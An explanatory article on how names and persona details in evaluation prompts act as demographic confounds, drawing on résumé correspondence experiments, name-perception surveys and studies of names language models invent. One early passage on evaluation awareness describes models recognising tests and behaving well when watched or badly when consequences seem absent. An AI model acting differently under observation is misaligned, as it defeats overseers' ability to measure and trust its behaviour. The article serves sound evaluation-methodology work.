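# Names, Ages and Persona Details as Unintended Demographic Cues in AI Evaluations

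## How a name or an age can distort a test

Researchers test large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, by giving them written prompts and scoring the responses. Many of these prompts describe fictional people: an accountant called Margaret who finds a discrepancy in the accounts, a 34-year-old with chest pain, a user who teaches history and sails at weekends. Margaret's name is usually incidental to the test, but it suggests a woman, probably not a young one, and sailing suggests money. If such hints change a model's answer, a test of honesty or medical advice also measures how the model treats women or the well-off.

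Behavioural evaluations look especially exposed. They test what a model tends to do, whereas capability tests measure what it can do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) calls these tendencies "propensities" and gives risk aversion as an example. A sum has a right answer, so competent models tend to agree on it whatever the name of the child buying apples. Whether to report a colleague's fraud has no such answer to keep responses consistent. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source tool for building behavioural tests, and its scoring is typical. A second model reads each conversation and rates from 1 to 10 how strongly the behaviour appeared. The headline result is the percentage of conversations that scored 7 or more, so comparisons are given as differences in percentage points.

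Testing a behaviour requires a situation, and most situations worth testing involve people. Social scientists call a short description of an invented situation a vignette. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) gives the usual reasons for using vignettes: researchers can vary one factor at a time, they can study events that would be unethical to stage, and a story gives more context than a bare survey question. These reasons also apply to testing models. For example, researchers can test whether a firm's AI assistant tells anyone about embezzlement without anyone embezzling from a real firm. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard sets of test items) and found that 40.7% used constructed tasks, such as questions about fictional conversations, while fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

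Models increasingly write the prompts too. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives three reasons: evaluations take a long time to build, they leak into the training data of later models, and they become outdated as capabilities improve. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a growing reliance on single-use test cases generated by a model. Bean and colleagues found model-generated items in 31.2% of the benchmarks in their sample, which ends in 2024, so the figure today is probably higher. In Bloom, the researcher describes a behaviour, and a model then invents the scenarios, including the simulated user and the standing instructions for the model under test. Another stage generates the user's side of the conversation. The researcher may never type a name or look at one. Yet Gupta and colleagues report that the choice of generating model can strongly shift the political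 slant of the scenarios.

Test writers are also under pressure to make prompts lifelike. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) explains why evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is taking a test, undermines results. A model may behave well because someone is watching, or badly because it infers that nothing in a simulation has consequences. The paper finds that current models tell tests from real use well above chance. A prompt about "Person A" and "Company B" looks like a test, so writers add personal details, mostly names, ages, jobs and hobbies.

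Each of these is a filler detail, included only to make a prompt complete or realistic. A demographic cue is any detail from which a reader or model may infer ethnicity, gender, age or class. The two overlap almost entirely, which causes problems because a model may infer demographics from a name like Margaret even if the prompt's writer meant it only as filler. Cues can be explicit ("I am a 60-year-old woman") or implicit, and *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) counts names, earlier conversation and dialect as implicit. A persona is a short description of an invented person that combines several cues. The prompt may use that person as the user, a character in the story or a role for the model to play.

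How much these cues distort a test depends on how they are distributed across the conditions it compares. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model reports senior wrongdoers less often than junior ones. They have a generator write scenarios in which the model under test plays an office assistant who finds evidence of theft. The thief is a director in condition 1 and a trainee in condition 0, and the generator has to give each thief a name.

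### One name throughout

The simplest choice is to call every thief Margaret. The name then doesn't bias the comparison between directors and trainees, but the test covers only thieves named Margaret. If the model defers to senior men and not to senior women, this test will show no effect of seniority, while the same test with every thief named David will show a large one. Each result is correct for the name used, but neither shows how the model treats wrongdoers in general.

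Psycholinguists have known this mistake since 1973, when Herbert Clark described the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) explains that researchers treat the particular words or sentences they used as the only ones of interest, ignore how much such items vary, and so make broad claims that rest on a quirk of the sample. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells the thought experiment behind the fallacy. Two experimenters compare nouns with verbs, each using a fixed handful of both and testing many participants. One finds a statistically significant advantage for nouns, and the other finds one for verbs. Testing more participants would not settle the dispute, because the results differ due to the words each experimenter chose.

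Adding runs to a language model test is like adding participants to a human study. Ten thousand runs with the name Margaret give a very precise estimate for Margaret, but they don't show whether the result holds for other names. The remedy is to treat names as a sample from a larger set in the analysis, as *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) recommends for experimental materials generally.

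Wells and Windschitl (1999), in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, regard using a single stimulus in every condition as only a limit on generality. That seems right for comparisons between conditions. It is less reassuring when the main result is an absolute rate ("the model reported the thief in 46% of cases"), because that rate includes the whole of any name effect.

### Names that differ between the conditions

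If the generator chooses the names, it may well give directors men's names and trainees women's names, since models tend to fit names to roles. Gender then becomes a confound, a variable that changes along with the factor under test, so a reader of the results mistakes the effect of gender for the effect of that factor.

A little algebra gives the size of the error. Let the reporting rate for a junior man be some baseline. Being senior adds the true effect; having a woman's name adds the name effect. The average for each condition is then the baseline, plus the true effect if the condition is the senior one, plus the name effect multiplied by the share of women's names in that condition. Subtract one average from the other and the baseline drops out:

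**observed difference = true effect + name effect × (share of cued names in condition 1 − share in condition 0)**

This is a simple case of omitted-variable bias. In *Making sense of sensitivity*, Cinelli and Hazlett (2020) summarize the bias as the confounder's "impact times its imbalance". For a yes-or-no attribute such as a woman's name, the imbalance is the difference between the two groups being compared in the share of cases with that attribute.

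Here is the seniority test with numbers. All of them are invented. The true effect of seniority is −5 points, so the model really does go easier on directors. A female name lowers reporting by 8 points. The generator gives women's names to 10% of the seniors and 70% of the juniors. Then

observed difference = −5 − 8 × (0.10 − 0.70) = −5 + 4.8 = −0.2 points.

Suppose the model reports 60% of junior men (another invented figure). It then reports 54.4% of juniors overall, because most of them are women and the model is lenient with women. It reports 54.2% of seniors, because it is also lenient with senior people. The two kinds of leniency nearly cancel out in the raw rates, so the researchers miss a real effect and conclude that rank makes no difference.

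If the shares are swapped, so that 70% of seniors and 10% of juniors have women's names, the observed difference is −9.8 points, nearly twice the true difference. If seniority had no effect, the original shares would still produce a difference of +4.8 points. The error comes from the imbalance between the groups, so it is zero when the shares are equal, whether both are 5% or both are 90%. A test whose cast is overwhelmingly male can therefore still compare seniors and juniors fairly, though the result applies mostly to men.

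Running more scenarios does not remove this bias. A million scenarios would still give an estimate of −0.2, with a very narrow margin of error. Cinelli and Hazlett point out that, in general, robustness to confounding does not depend on sample size. They also use the formula in reverse to work out how strong a confounder would have to be to explain a result away. In the example, an imbalance of 62.5 percentage points (5 divided by 8) would exactly cancel the 5-point effect. Anyone can count the names in a set of prompts and check whether the imbalance is close to that.

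The formula assumes that the name effect is the same in both conditions. Suppose instead that a woman's name lowers reporting by 8 points among juniors and makes no difference among seniors. Then seniority lowers reporting by 5 points for men and raises it by 3 for women, so there is no single "true effect". Any result has to specify whom it applies to, which was also the problem with the test full of Margarets.

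Imbalance is most extreme when each condition has only one name. If every director is David and every trainee is Emily, the invented figures give −5 − 8 × (0 − 1) = +3 points, which reverses the sign of the effect. Wells and Windschitl call this a diametrical error, a significant result in the opposite direction to the truth, and they note that extra participants make it *more* likely when each category has a single representative. They illustrate the problem with a study that tests whether people think authors with longer first names are cleverer by comparing an author called Fred with one called Mirajoul. Nobody would accept that test, because the names obviously differ in more than length. They argue that the same design goes unnoticed when the categories are familiar ones like male and female. They suggest restating the finding with the actual names in it. "The model is more lenient with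 junior staff" then becomes "The model reported Emily less often than David", which makes it easier to ask whether the names explain the difference.

Using two names per category is only a limited safeguard. Even if the categories do not truly differ, there is a one-in-three chance that both names in one will outscore both names in the other, and with enough runs that gap will look like a solid result.

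Confounds of this kind can enter a test by accident. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a bias test set in which an unresolved "a(n)" appeared in 27% of the prompts about men and 47% of those about non-binary people.

Assigning seniority by coin flip doesn't help either if the generator picks the name afterwards, because the name will still depend on the rank. Leaving names out has a related weakness. In *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) point out that people who read one fact about an invented case revise their beliefs about other facts. For example, people told that a country is a democracy become more likely to think it is in Europe. Information equivalence means that a cue changes beliefs only about the attribute the researcher intends it to signal. When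 this condition fails, the measured effect may not match the one the researcher wanted to measure. A model that reads "the director" with no name attached may still respond as if the director were a man of sixty, and counting names would not reveal that imbalance.

### Names that vary at random

If a program draws each name from a list without regard to rank, directors and trainees get women's names equally often on average. The expected bias is therefore zero, though chance imbalances can remain in any one test. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* states the general rule that, under random assignment, the difference between groups is the effect of the treatment plus some random noise.

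The noise from randomly assigned names depends on the number of scenarios. Assume again the invented 8-point name effect, with each scenario having an even chance of getting a woman's name. With 100 scenarios per condition, chance imbalance typically moves the observed difference by about 0.6 points in either direction, which is tolerable. With 10 per condition, the shift is about 1.8 points. Reducing it requires fresh draws of names, because rerunning the same 10 scenarios, even a thousand times each, leaves their names unchanged.

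"At random" has to mean by a random draw that is independent of the condition. A generator can produce varied names without randomising them. For example, it can give forty directors forty different men's names.

### When the name is the subject

Some studies look for demographic bias, so they measure the effect of a name on purpose. Their basic method is the name swap, which means running the same prompt again with only the person's name changed and comparing the answers. In these studies, seniority becomes the possible confound, so it must not vary with the name. If the generator gives men more senior jobs, a difference in the answers could come from the name or from the seniority.

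The seniority test belongs to a different group, along with most tests of honesty, refusal or reasoning. It isn't meant to study gender, so any effect of the name contaminates the result. Bean and colleagues advise benchmark designers to "measure the phenomenon and only the phenomenon", and their examples of unintended influences include strict answer formats and background knowledge. A name can also affect the result, and is easier to overlook because it looks like an incidental detail.

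Studies of bias are still useful to this second group, because they show that name effects exist and roughly how large they can be. But names distort a comparison only if the model responds to them and they are unevenly distributed across the conditions, and bias studies can't show how another test distributes its names. A designer also can't safely assume that a name effect from a hiring study applies to a test about theft, since a model may favour a group in one task and not in another. The designer has to run a name swap on the test's own prompts and count the names in each condition.

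## Job applications sent to human employers

Social scientists developed name swaps to study employers, long before language models existed. In these studies, called correspondence experiments, a researcher sends employers matched fictitious applications that differ in a cue such as the name, and compares the replies. Researchers in Britain were doing this by 1970. In the best-known example, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent thousands of résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago.

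Earlier American studies had sent pairs of actors, one Black and one white, to apply in person for the same jobs. Trainers matched them on height, dress and dialect, but could not remove every difference an interviewer might notice. The actors also knew what the study was about, and they were so expensive that studies used few pairs, so a single badly matched pair could drive the result. Sending résumés avoids these problems because researchers can put either name on an otherwise identical résumé.

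Bertrand and Mullainathan built their applicants from real résumés on two job sites. They removed the names and moved each career from one city to the other by changing the schools and employers. They chose new names from the birth certificates of babies born in Massachusetts between 1974 and 1979, picking those whose frequency differed most between Black and white babies. Then they asked people in public places around Chicago, 30 for each name, what race they associated with it. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black on the birth certificates but which many people did not associate with Black people. They kept nine first names for each combination of race and sex.

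For "Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?", Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper ads in Boston and Chicago between July 2001 and May 2002. The ads were for sales, clerical, administrative and customer-service jobs. They sent most employers four résumés, two stronger and two weaker, and randomly gave one résumé in each pair a Black name and the other a white name. Of the 4,870 résumés, those with white names received callbacks 9.65% of the time and those with Black names 6.45%. White names therefore received about 50% more callbacks, a gap of 3.2 percentage points, and the ratio was almost the same in both cities. An extra year of work experience raised the callback rate by about 0.4 points, so having a white name raised it about as much as eight more years of experience.

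The penalty for Black names also seemed to depend on the rest of the résumé. A stronger résumé raised callbacks from 8.5% to 10.8% for white names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names. A researcher who tested résumé quality using only Black names would conclude that quality hardly matters, and an AI evaluation whose names all suggest one group has the same problem. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the overall gap, because in samples of this size the difference between the two improvements could easily be due to chance.

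Callback rates varied widely even among names associated with the same race. Employers called back 7.9% of résumés with the white-sounding name Emily and 13.1% of those with Kristen, compared with 2.2% for the Black-sounding name Aisha and 9.6% for Ebony. Comparing only Emily with Ebony would have made employers appear to favour Black applicants. Much of this variation may be chance, because each female name appeared on only about 200 résumés and each male name on about 70.

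Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, ran a far larger experiment, big enough to examine individual companies. They sent about 84,000 applications to 108 of the largest US employers. For each firm, they sampled up to 125 entry-level jobs, each in a different county, and aimed to send eight applications per job. They started with Bertrand and Mullainathan's first names and added ten more for each race and sex group from a database of North Carolina speeding tickets. Combined with surnames from the census, these made about 500 full names per group, enough that no firm received the same name twice.

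Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of hearing from the employer by 2.1 percentage points. White names got about 9% more contacts, compared with 50% more in Bertrand and Mullainathan's earlier study. Much of that difference arises because employers contacted 24% of these applicants but only about 8% of those in the earlier study. The absolute gaps were closer, at 2.1 and 3.2 percentage points.

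The racial gap varied widely between firms. After allowing for sampling error, its standard deviation across companies was 1.9 points, nearly as large as the average gap. The fifth of firms with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 firms as discriminating against Black names, and expected at most about one of these to be a false positive. Gaps tended to be larger in sectors where staff deal with customers, and much smaller at firms that called applicants back from the same central phone numbers.

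Male and female applicants did equally well overall, but the gap between them had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across firms, because some firms favoured men and others favoured women. Someone who looked only at the pooled figure would have concluded that employers ignored sex. An average could also hide the effect of a name in a test of a language model, if the name raises the score in some scenarios and lowers it in others.

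### Class in a first name

Neither experiment told employers an applicant's race. Employers saw a name, and names also carry information about family background. Fryer and Levitt (2003), in *The Causes and Consequences of Distinctively Black Names*, measured how much, using records of more than sixteen million births in California between 1961 and 2000. They scored every name from 0 to 100:

**Black name index = 100 × share of Black babies with the name ÷ (share of Black babies with it + share of white babies with it)**

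Fryer and Levitt score names by how common they are among Black babies relative to white babies. A name equally common in both groups scores 50, and one four times as common among Black babies scores 80. In the 1960s, the score revealed little about a family. Distinctively Black names then spread quickly among many kinds of Black parents in the early 1970s, which Fryer and Levitt tentatively attribute to the Black Power movement. By the 1980s and 1990s, such names were a much stronger sign that a mother was young, poor or unmarried.

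Even for Black women born in 1973 and 1974, a name gave some information about family background. A woman with a name that no white woman has was 10 percentage points more likely to have had a teenage mother, and 9 points more likely to have had an unmarried one, than a woman of the same age, education and zip code whose name was equally common among Black and white women. An employer might use the name as a clue to such things, though Fryer and Levitt note that this would be illegal.

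They also found little sign that a distinctively Black name harmed a woman's later life, once they controlled for the circumstances of her birth. This is consistent with the résumé studies, because a name can reduce callbacks without doing measurable harm over a lifetime. Employers who discriminate will see the applicant's race at the interview anyway, other employers do not discriminate, and most people find work in ways other than answering an ad.

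The names in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment exaggerated the class difference between white and Black people. In Massachusetts, 83.9% of white girls and 70.2% of Black girls born between 1970 and 1986 had a mother who had finished high school, a gap of 13.7 points. Among girls with the names used in the experiment, the figures were 91.7% and 61.0%, a gap of 30.7 points. For boys, the gap was 14.6 points overall and 25 points among those with the experiment's names.

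In all four groups of names, callbacks were negatively correlated with mothers' education, the opposite of what we would expect if employers were reacting to the class background a name suggests. For example, employers called back 9.1% of applicants named Latonya, a name for which only 31% of mothers had finished high school, but 2.2% of those named Aisha, for which 77% had. A better address also helped Black-named applicants no more than white-named ones. Bertrand and Mullainathan argue that it should have helped them more if their names mainly suggested a poor background.

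Correlations across eight or nine names are weak evidence. Kline and colleagues had around 1,100 applications per first name and also found no statistically significant differences between names of the same race and sex. Their result is more persuasive, but both tests compare Black names with other Black names, so they can detect a class effect only if employers associate some of those names with a lower class than others. An employer who assumes that anyone called Aisha or Latonya grew up poor will treat the two alike, and the class effect will be indistinguishable from an effect of race.

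### What people hear in a name

An employer's decision depends on what the employer believes about a name, which birth records don't show. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, asked 7,881 Americans to type in the race they associated with first names, some with surnames attached. He chose the names using New York birth records, which let him separate race from class. For instance, boys named DaQuan and boys named Jabari are equally likely to have Black mothers (about 92%), but 12.8% of the mothers who chose DaQuan had been to college, compared with 56.8% of those who chose Jabari.

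Class strongly affected how often respondents recognized the race of a name. They answered "black" 91.8% of the time for Black names from the quarter with the least educated mothers, but 59.5% of the time for those from the quarter with the most educated mothers. White names showed a weaker pattern in the other direction, with recognition rising from 64.0% to 75.7%. People also inferred race from class. In *What Race Is Lacey?*, student volunteers rating first names were four times as likely to call a "white" name Black when they thought the mother was uneducated.

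The names that signal race most reliably also tend to suggest poverty. If an experimenter switches to higher-class Black names, many employers will not realise the applicant is Black, which shrinks the measured gap. For example, suppose employers penalise applicants they believe to be Black by 3 points, but only 60% of employers infer from the name that the applicant is Black, and the rest assume the applicant is white. The experiment will then show a penalty of 1.8 points.

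A matching surname makes Black first names somewhat easier to recognise. Respondents recognised these names 75.0% of the time with no surname, 82.5% with a surname such as Washington, and 66.5% with a typically white surname. Gaddis describes three correspondence experiments on for-profit college credentials that ran at similar times and in many of the same cities but reached different conclusions about race. One signalled Black applicants through surnames alone, with generic or white first names, and found no discrimination. Many employers may not have noticed the cue, though the studies also differed in other ways.

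Gaddis counted 89 correspondence experiments that used names to signal race. Fewer than one in five had tested how people perceived those names, and more than a third reused names from Bertrand and Mullainathan or another published list.

*Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) directly measured perceived class, the social and economic status that people infer from a name. Across five surveys, 11,530 Americans made about 152,000 judgments of education, income or class. They rated white and Asian names highest, Black names lower and Hispanic names lowest. The ranges for white and Black names barely overlapped, so employers who share these beliefs would infer a lower class from nearly every Black name in an experiment. This makes the limitation of the name-by-name tests serious.

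This breaks Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey's condition of information equivalence, because the names change beliefs about class as well as race. Random assignment does not prevent that. A random draw makes Lakisha's résumés as good as Emily's on average, but has no influence on what an employer imagines when reading either name. The arithmetic resembles that for an uneven cast of characters, with beliefs in place of head counts:

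**name gap = effect of perceived race + effect of perceived class × difference in perceived class**

Suppose, again with invented figures, that employers ignore race and call back 10% of the applicants they think are middle class and 7% of those they think are working class. If 80% of employers think Emily is middle class and 40% think Lakisha is, they will call back 9.4% of applicants named Emily and 8.2% of those named Lakisha. The experimenter will report a racial penalty of 1.2 percentage points, although the gap comes entirely from perceived class.

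Researchers can state an applicant's class outright so that employers don't have to guess it. Dafoe and his co-authors found that adding background details evens out beliefs about those details and closely related ones, but not other beliefs. Names can still affect guesses about class when a degree is given. In Crabtree and colleagues' fifth survey, each person read one sentence giving a name and a degree, then judged the named person's class. People rated Black names as lower class than white names with the same degree. The gap was much smaller when the degree came from an Ivy League university, so a strong enough class signal does seem to override most of what the name suggests.

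### Age and foreignness

Names go in and out of fashion, so they also suggest an age. Johfre (2020) tested 228 American names and found that most signal age strongly. People were much more likely to think of older-sounding names as white than as Black. A researcher who gives the senior staff in a story old-fashioned names may unintentionally make them seem both older and whiter.

Johfre found that people's guesses about the age of someone with a given name matched poorly with the average birth year of people who have that name, so looking up birth years is not a safe way to control for the age a name suggests. Bertrand and Mullainathan drew all their names from babies born in the same six years, but employers may still have pictured some applicants as older than others.

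A stated age is easier to control. Kline and colleagues randomly assigned each applicant a date of birth implying an age between 22 and 58, and chose a high-school graduation date to match. Applicants over 40 were 0.6 percentage points less likely to hear back. This penalty was much smaller than the one for Black names, and it also varied between firms.

Perceived foreignness is a particular problem with Hispanic and Asian names. Crabtree, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity*, asked people whether they thought a person with a particular name was a US citizen. Hispanic names scored roughly 20 points lower than white ones. Respondents were more likely to think that people with Asian surnames were citizens if they had an English first name. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a survey that compares a political candidate called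 Hillary Clinton with one called Yuriko Koike. Voters might take Koike to be Asian, but also highly educated, well paid and not American. Some of these beliefs could help her and others could hurt her, so the unintended signals could make the effect of race look larger or smaller than it is.

### Lists of tested names

The 2023 paper by Crabtree, Kim and colleagues is mainly a public dataset of more than 44,000 evaluations of 600 full names. The 4,026 raters judged each name's race, income, education and citizenship. They correctly identified the race of names from their own racial group 85% of the time and of names from other groups 71% of the time, so how a name is perceived depends on the reader as well as the name. The same three surveys supply most of the education and income findings in the 2022 article on class, so the two papers should not count as independent confirmation of each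 other.

*Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (Elder and Hayes, 2023) provides ratings of perceived race for 1,000 first names and 21 surnames, and ratings of 336 first names on 26 social and personal characteristics. The ratings on these characteristics vary widely even among names of the same race and gender. Two names that people perceive as Black women's names may therefore differ in many other ways, and choosing one at random from a short list can introduce an unplanned difference.

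These lists apply to American readers. For Germany, *Perceived Biological and Social Characteristics* provides ratings of 2,000 first names for sex, foreign origin and familiarity, with further estimates of age, education, intelligence, warmth and other qualities. Most of the top names for intelligence and competence were men's, and all the top names for warmth and attractiveness were women's. Even a list of only native-sounding names would bring those stereotypes into an experiment.

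Ratings are limited as evidence because they record what people guess when a survey asks them to, and a recruiter with a pile of résumés may never think about the applicant's parents. People may also believe something about a name without acting on it. *An Empirical Justification for the Use of Racially Distinctive Names* (2017) examined this with a correspondence experiment, and Crabtree and colleagues count it among the studies suggesting that class signals do not influence how people respond. Language models show a similar gap. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) found that most models associated elite Chilean surnames with high status but barely changed their decisions. Names clearly suggest class, but how much of the callback gap comes from class is still uncertain.

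### Whether class is a confound at all

Suppose the employers in Boston had rejected Lakisha only because they assumed she was poor. Some researchers would say the experiment had measured class prejudice rather than racial discrimination. Others would say that assuming a Black woman is poor, and rejecting her for it, is a large part of what racial discrimination is.

In *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (2016), the political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow treat race as a composite of parts that include skin colour, dialect, religion, neighbourhood and class. An old objection from statistics holds that race cannot count as a cause because no experimenter can assign it. Sen and Wasow reply that experimenters can vary some of the parts and measure how decision-makers respond. On this view, the 3.2-point gap is the effect of showing employers those names, including everything the names bring to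 mind. Class confounds the result only if a researcher claims to have isolated some other part of race. To measure how much class contributes, a researcher should vary it separately, for example by giving both Emily and Lakisha a privileged background on some résumés and a modest one on others.

Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a legal scholar and sociologist, argues in her 2019 article *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* that race can't be isolated because it is made up of social meanings and relations. If a researcher holds all of those fixed, there is no race left to vary. The title refers to a television sketch in which Murphy is made up as a white man, as if a person could switch race while everything else about them stayed the same. A callback gap can still be evidence of discrimination, but only together with an account of what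 the racial category means in that society and why it is wrong for employers to act on it.

For Sen and Wasow, comparing DaQuan with Jabari is a useful experiment because the names differ in perceived class but are equally likely to belong to a Black person. If Kohler-Hausmann is right, replacing DaQuan with Jabari only shows how employers treat a different group of Black applicants, and is not a purer measure of race. Employers may also fail to recognise these applicants' names as Black.

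Bertrand and Mullainathan had suggested in a footnote the more practical standard of treating class as a separate concern only if the chosen names exaggerate how much poorer Black Americans are than white Americans on average. The names they chose do exaggerate this gap, by 17 points in mothers' education for women's names and about 10 for men's. Kline and colleagues set aside the question of motive because US law prohibits treating applicants differently by race, whether the employer acts on dislike or on a guess about productivity.

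Crabtree and colleagues say that how much the extra signals matter depends on what the researcher wants to know. That seems right, and it means the dispute matters less for tests that are not about demographics, because an uneven spread of names biases such a test whether the model responds to race, supposed class or both.

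## The people language models invent

In a correspondence experiment, a person picks the names and can count them before sending anything out, but a language model that writes prompts picks the names itself, often using very few. In *AI Names*, Voss asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to name a software developer in a novel, and it answered "Marcus Chen" all 100 times.

When Voss tried other characters, all 100 women living in York were named Eleanor, and 99 of 100 men living there were named Thomas. The plumbers had more varied names, such as Mario Castellano, Frank Kowalski and Eddie Kozlowski. But all 100 had men's names, and most had Italian, Polish or Irish surnames, so a long list of different names can still carry much the same demographic cues.

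This was a blog post about one model and one form of request, so it is only an illustration. Larger studies also find name concentration, the tendency of a model to give many invented people the same few names. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, collected 44,782 stories in four languages from 20 models. When the models had no special instructions about names, a model's favourite name accounted for more than a fifth of its characters on average. The paper's main measure is the chance that two characters picked at random from a model's stories share a name:

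**chance of a shared name = sum, over all names, of count × (count − 1) ÷ [total characters × (total characters − 1)]**

If 22 of 100 characters are called Elias and the other 78 all have different names, the chance that two characters picked at random share a name is 22 × 21 ÷ (100 × 99), or 4.7%. The actual average was 7.3%, partly because other names also repeat and partly because some models repeat names much more than others. The rate was 18.8% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and 3.8% for GPT-5.4 Nano. Letting a model reason before it wrote did not reduce the repetition.

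These names often differ from the most popular real ones. In English, Spanish and German, none of the five most common invented names was among the five most common in birth records. In French, Léo topped both lists, but it accounted for 16.6% of characters and 0.7% of births. Only about half of the characters in the English stories had a first name that appears in US birth records. This makes it hard to tell what the names suggest to a reader, because researchers usually rely on birth records or on ratings of real people's names.

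The most common names also differ between models, and between versions of the same model. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) gave models 30 prompts that each asked for one fictional expert. "Elena Vasquez" appeared in 66% of responses from Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, but only 6% of those from the later Sonnet 4.6. Gemini 2.5 Flash used "Aris Thorne" in 93% of its responses. These differences are far too large to be chance, even with only 30 prompts. Brzozowski and Chung think the developer deliberately suppressed "Elena Vasquez", though a change in training data could have had the same effect.

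They also report that some names tend to appear together. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4 for two experts, Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen appeared together in 23% of responses. This is only slightly more than the 18% expected if the model chose the names independently, since Elena appeared in 60% of responses and Marcus in 30%. The evidence is stronger across all nine Claude versions tested, where the pair appeared in 26 of 270 responses, about twice as many as independent choices would give. In a test scenario with a manager and an employee, one person's name may therefore partly predict the other's.

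### Searching for the source of Elias

The most detailed search for a cause is *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026). Hamilton and Mimno asked each of four models for a story in five slightly different wordings, 1,000 times per wording, for a total of 20,000 stories. "Elias" appeared in 26.5% of the stories, "Mara" in 16.7% and "Elara" in 13.1%. Half of the stories mentioned a lighthouse.

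The models share a kind of story, but each uses a different name most often, which the pooled percentages don't show. Elias came mostly from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Mara from GPT-5.4 Mini and Elara from OLMo, a model built by the Allen Institute for AI. Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly used any of the three, although it wrote about lighthouses more than any other model.

Hamilton and Mimno first checked whether the models were imitating published fiction. In 2,700 contemporary English novels, "Elias" occurs 2.7 times per million words. In the generated stories it occurs 2,428 times per million, about 900 times as often. The name is even rarer in amateur stories from Reddit than in the novels.

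They next searched the enormous body of text, mostly from the web, that OLMo first trained on and that the Allen Institute publishes. They built a classifier to pick out the fiction and found "Elias" there only 4 times per million words.

Developers then post-train the model on example responses and judgments about which of several responses is better. The 78,958 stories in OLMo's post-training data used the names more often, with "Elias" at 53 per million words and "Elara" at 108. But only 3,053 of the stories, about 4%, contained any of the 11 words, including the three names and "lighthouse", that Hamilton and Mimno identified as most typical of the generated stories.

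The fairest comparison is between this data and OLMo's own stories, since the other three models trained on different material. OLMo used "Elara" about 6,600 times per million words, about 60 times as often as the stories in its post-training data. Frequency in that data alone therefore can't explain the pattern. If OLMo simply reproduced the mix of stories it trained on, it would write a lot of fan fiction about cartoons and video games and only occasionally mention a lighthouse.

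Something in training must amplify a small part of the data. One clue is that the typical words became more common in the later stages of post-training. They appeared in 3.0% of the stories in the example responses, 8.0% of those in the preference data and 10.9% of those used for reinforcement learning, in which the model gets a score for each response. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that alignment training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which are both common in the post-training stories, and leaves safer options such as a gentle tale about a lighthouse keeper.

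Mozo Quesada and colleagues review another suspected cause, which is that people who compare responses tend to prefer familiar text, so training on their preferences rewards typical answers and makes unusual ones rarer. This would explain why a model keeps using a few names, but not why one of them is Elara, a name almost no character in the novels has. Both explanations could be true, since one concerns which stories survive and the other how strongly a model comes to favour them.

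Neither has had a decisive test. Hamilton and Mimno did not retrain OLMo without the 3,053 stories to see whether the name Elara disappeared, so Mozo Quesada and colleagues overstate the result when they credit them with tracing the pattern to its source documents.

### Invented workers in 41 occupations

Accountants, nurses and engineers are common in evaluations. *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examines how models invent people with ordinary jobs. It covers over 1.5 million personas from GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium, across 41 US occupations, with up to 10,000 profiles per occupation from each model. Each prompt named a US occupation and asked for a profile with seven fields, including name, age, gender, ethnicity and salary. Each request ran in a separate conversation, so a model could not balance one profile against another.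 The paper compares the personas with 2023 figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

Averaged over occupations and models, the share of white workers was 31 percentage points lower than in the real workforce, and the share of Black workers was 9 points lower. The share of Hispanic workers was 17 points higher, and the share of Asian workers was 12 points higher. The gap for Black workers is smaller in percentage points than the gap for white workers, but it equals most of Black workers' share of the real workforce.

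Part of the white shortfall comes from how the two sources label people. The official statistics treat Hispanic ethnicity separately from race, so they count many workers as both Hispanic and white, but the models gave fewer than 1% of personas more than one label. This difference is why the four gaps add up to −11 points instead of roughly zero, and it could account for about a third of the white shortfall.

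An average gap can arise in two ways. A model might add the same number of Hispanic workers to every occupation, or it might add them mainly to occupations that already have many. Van der Linden and colleagues separate these with a regression across the occupations:

**log-odds of a group's share among the personas = α + β × (real share − median real share)**

The uniform shift is calculated from α, the model's log-odds for an occupation where the group's real share is at the median. The researchers convert α to a percentage and subtract the real share. For Black workers, α is −5.81, which converts to 0.3%. The real share at the median is about 11%, so the shift is −10.8 points. The slope, β, measures how fast the group's share among the personas rises as its real share rises. If the share among the personas rises faster than the real share, the model exaggerates existing differences between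 occupations.

The models exaggerated these differences for white, Hispanic and Asian workers, and slightly for women. For Black workers, the differences were smaller than in reality because the models left them out of nearly every occupation, with exceptions such as security guard and bus driver.

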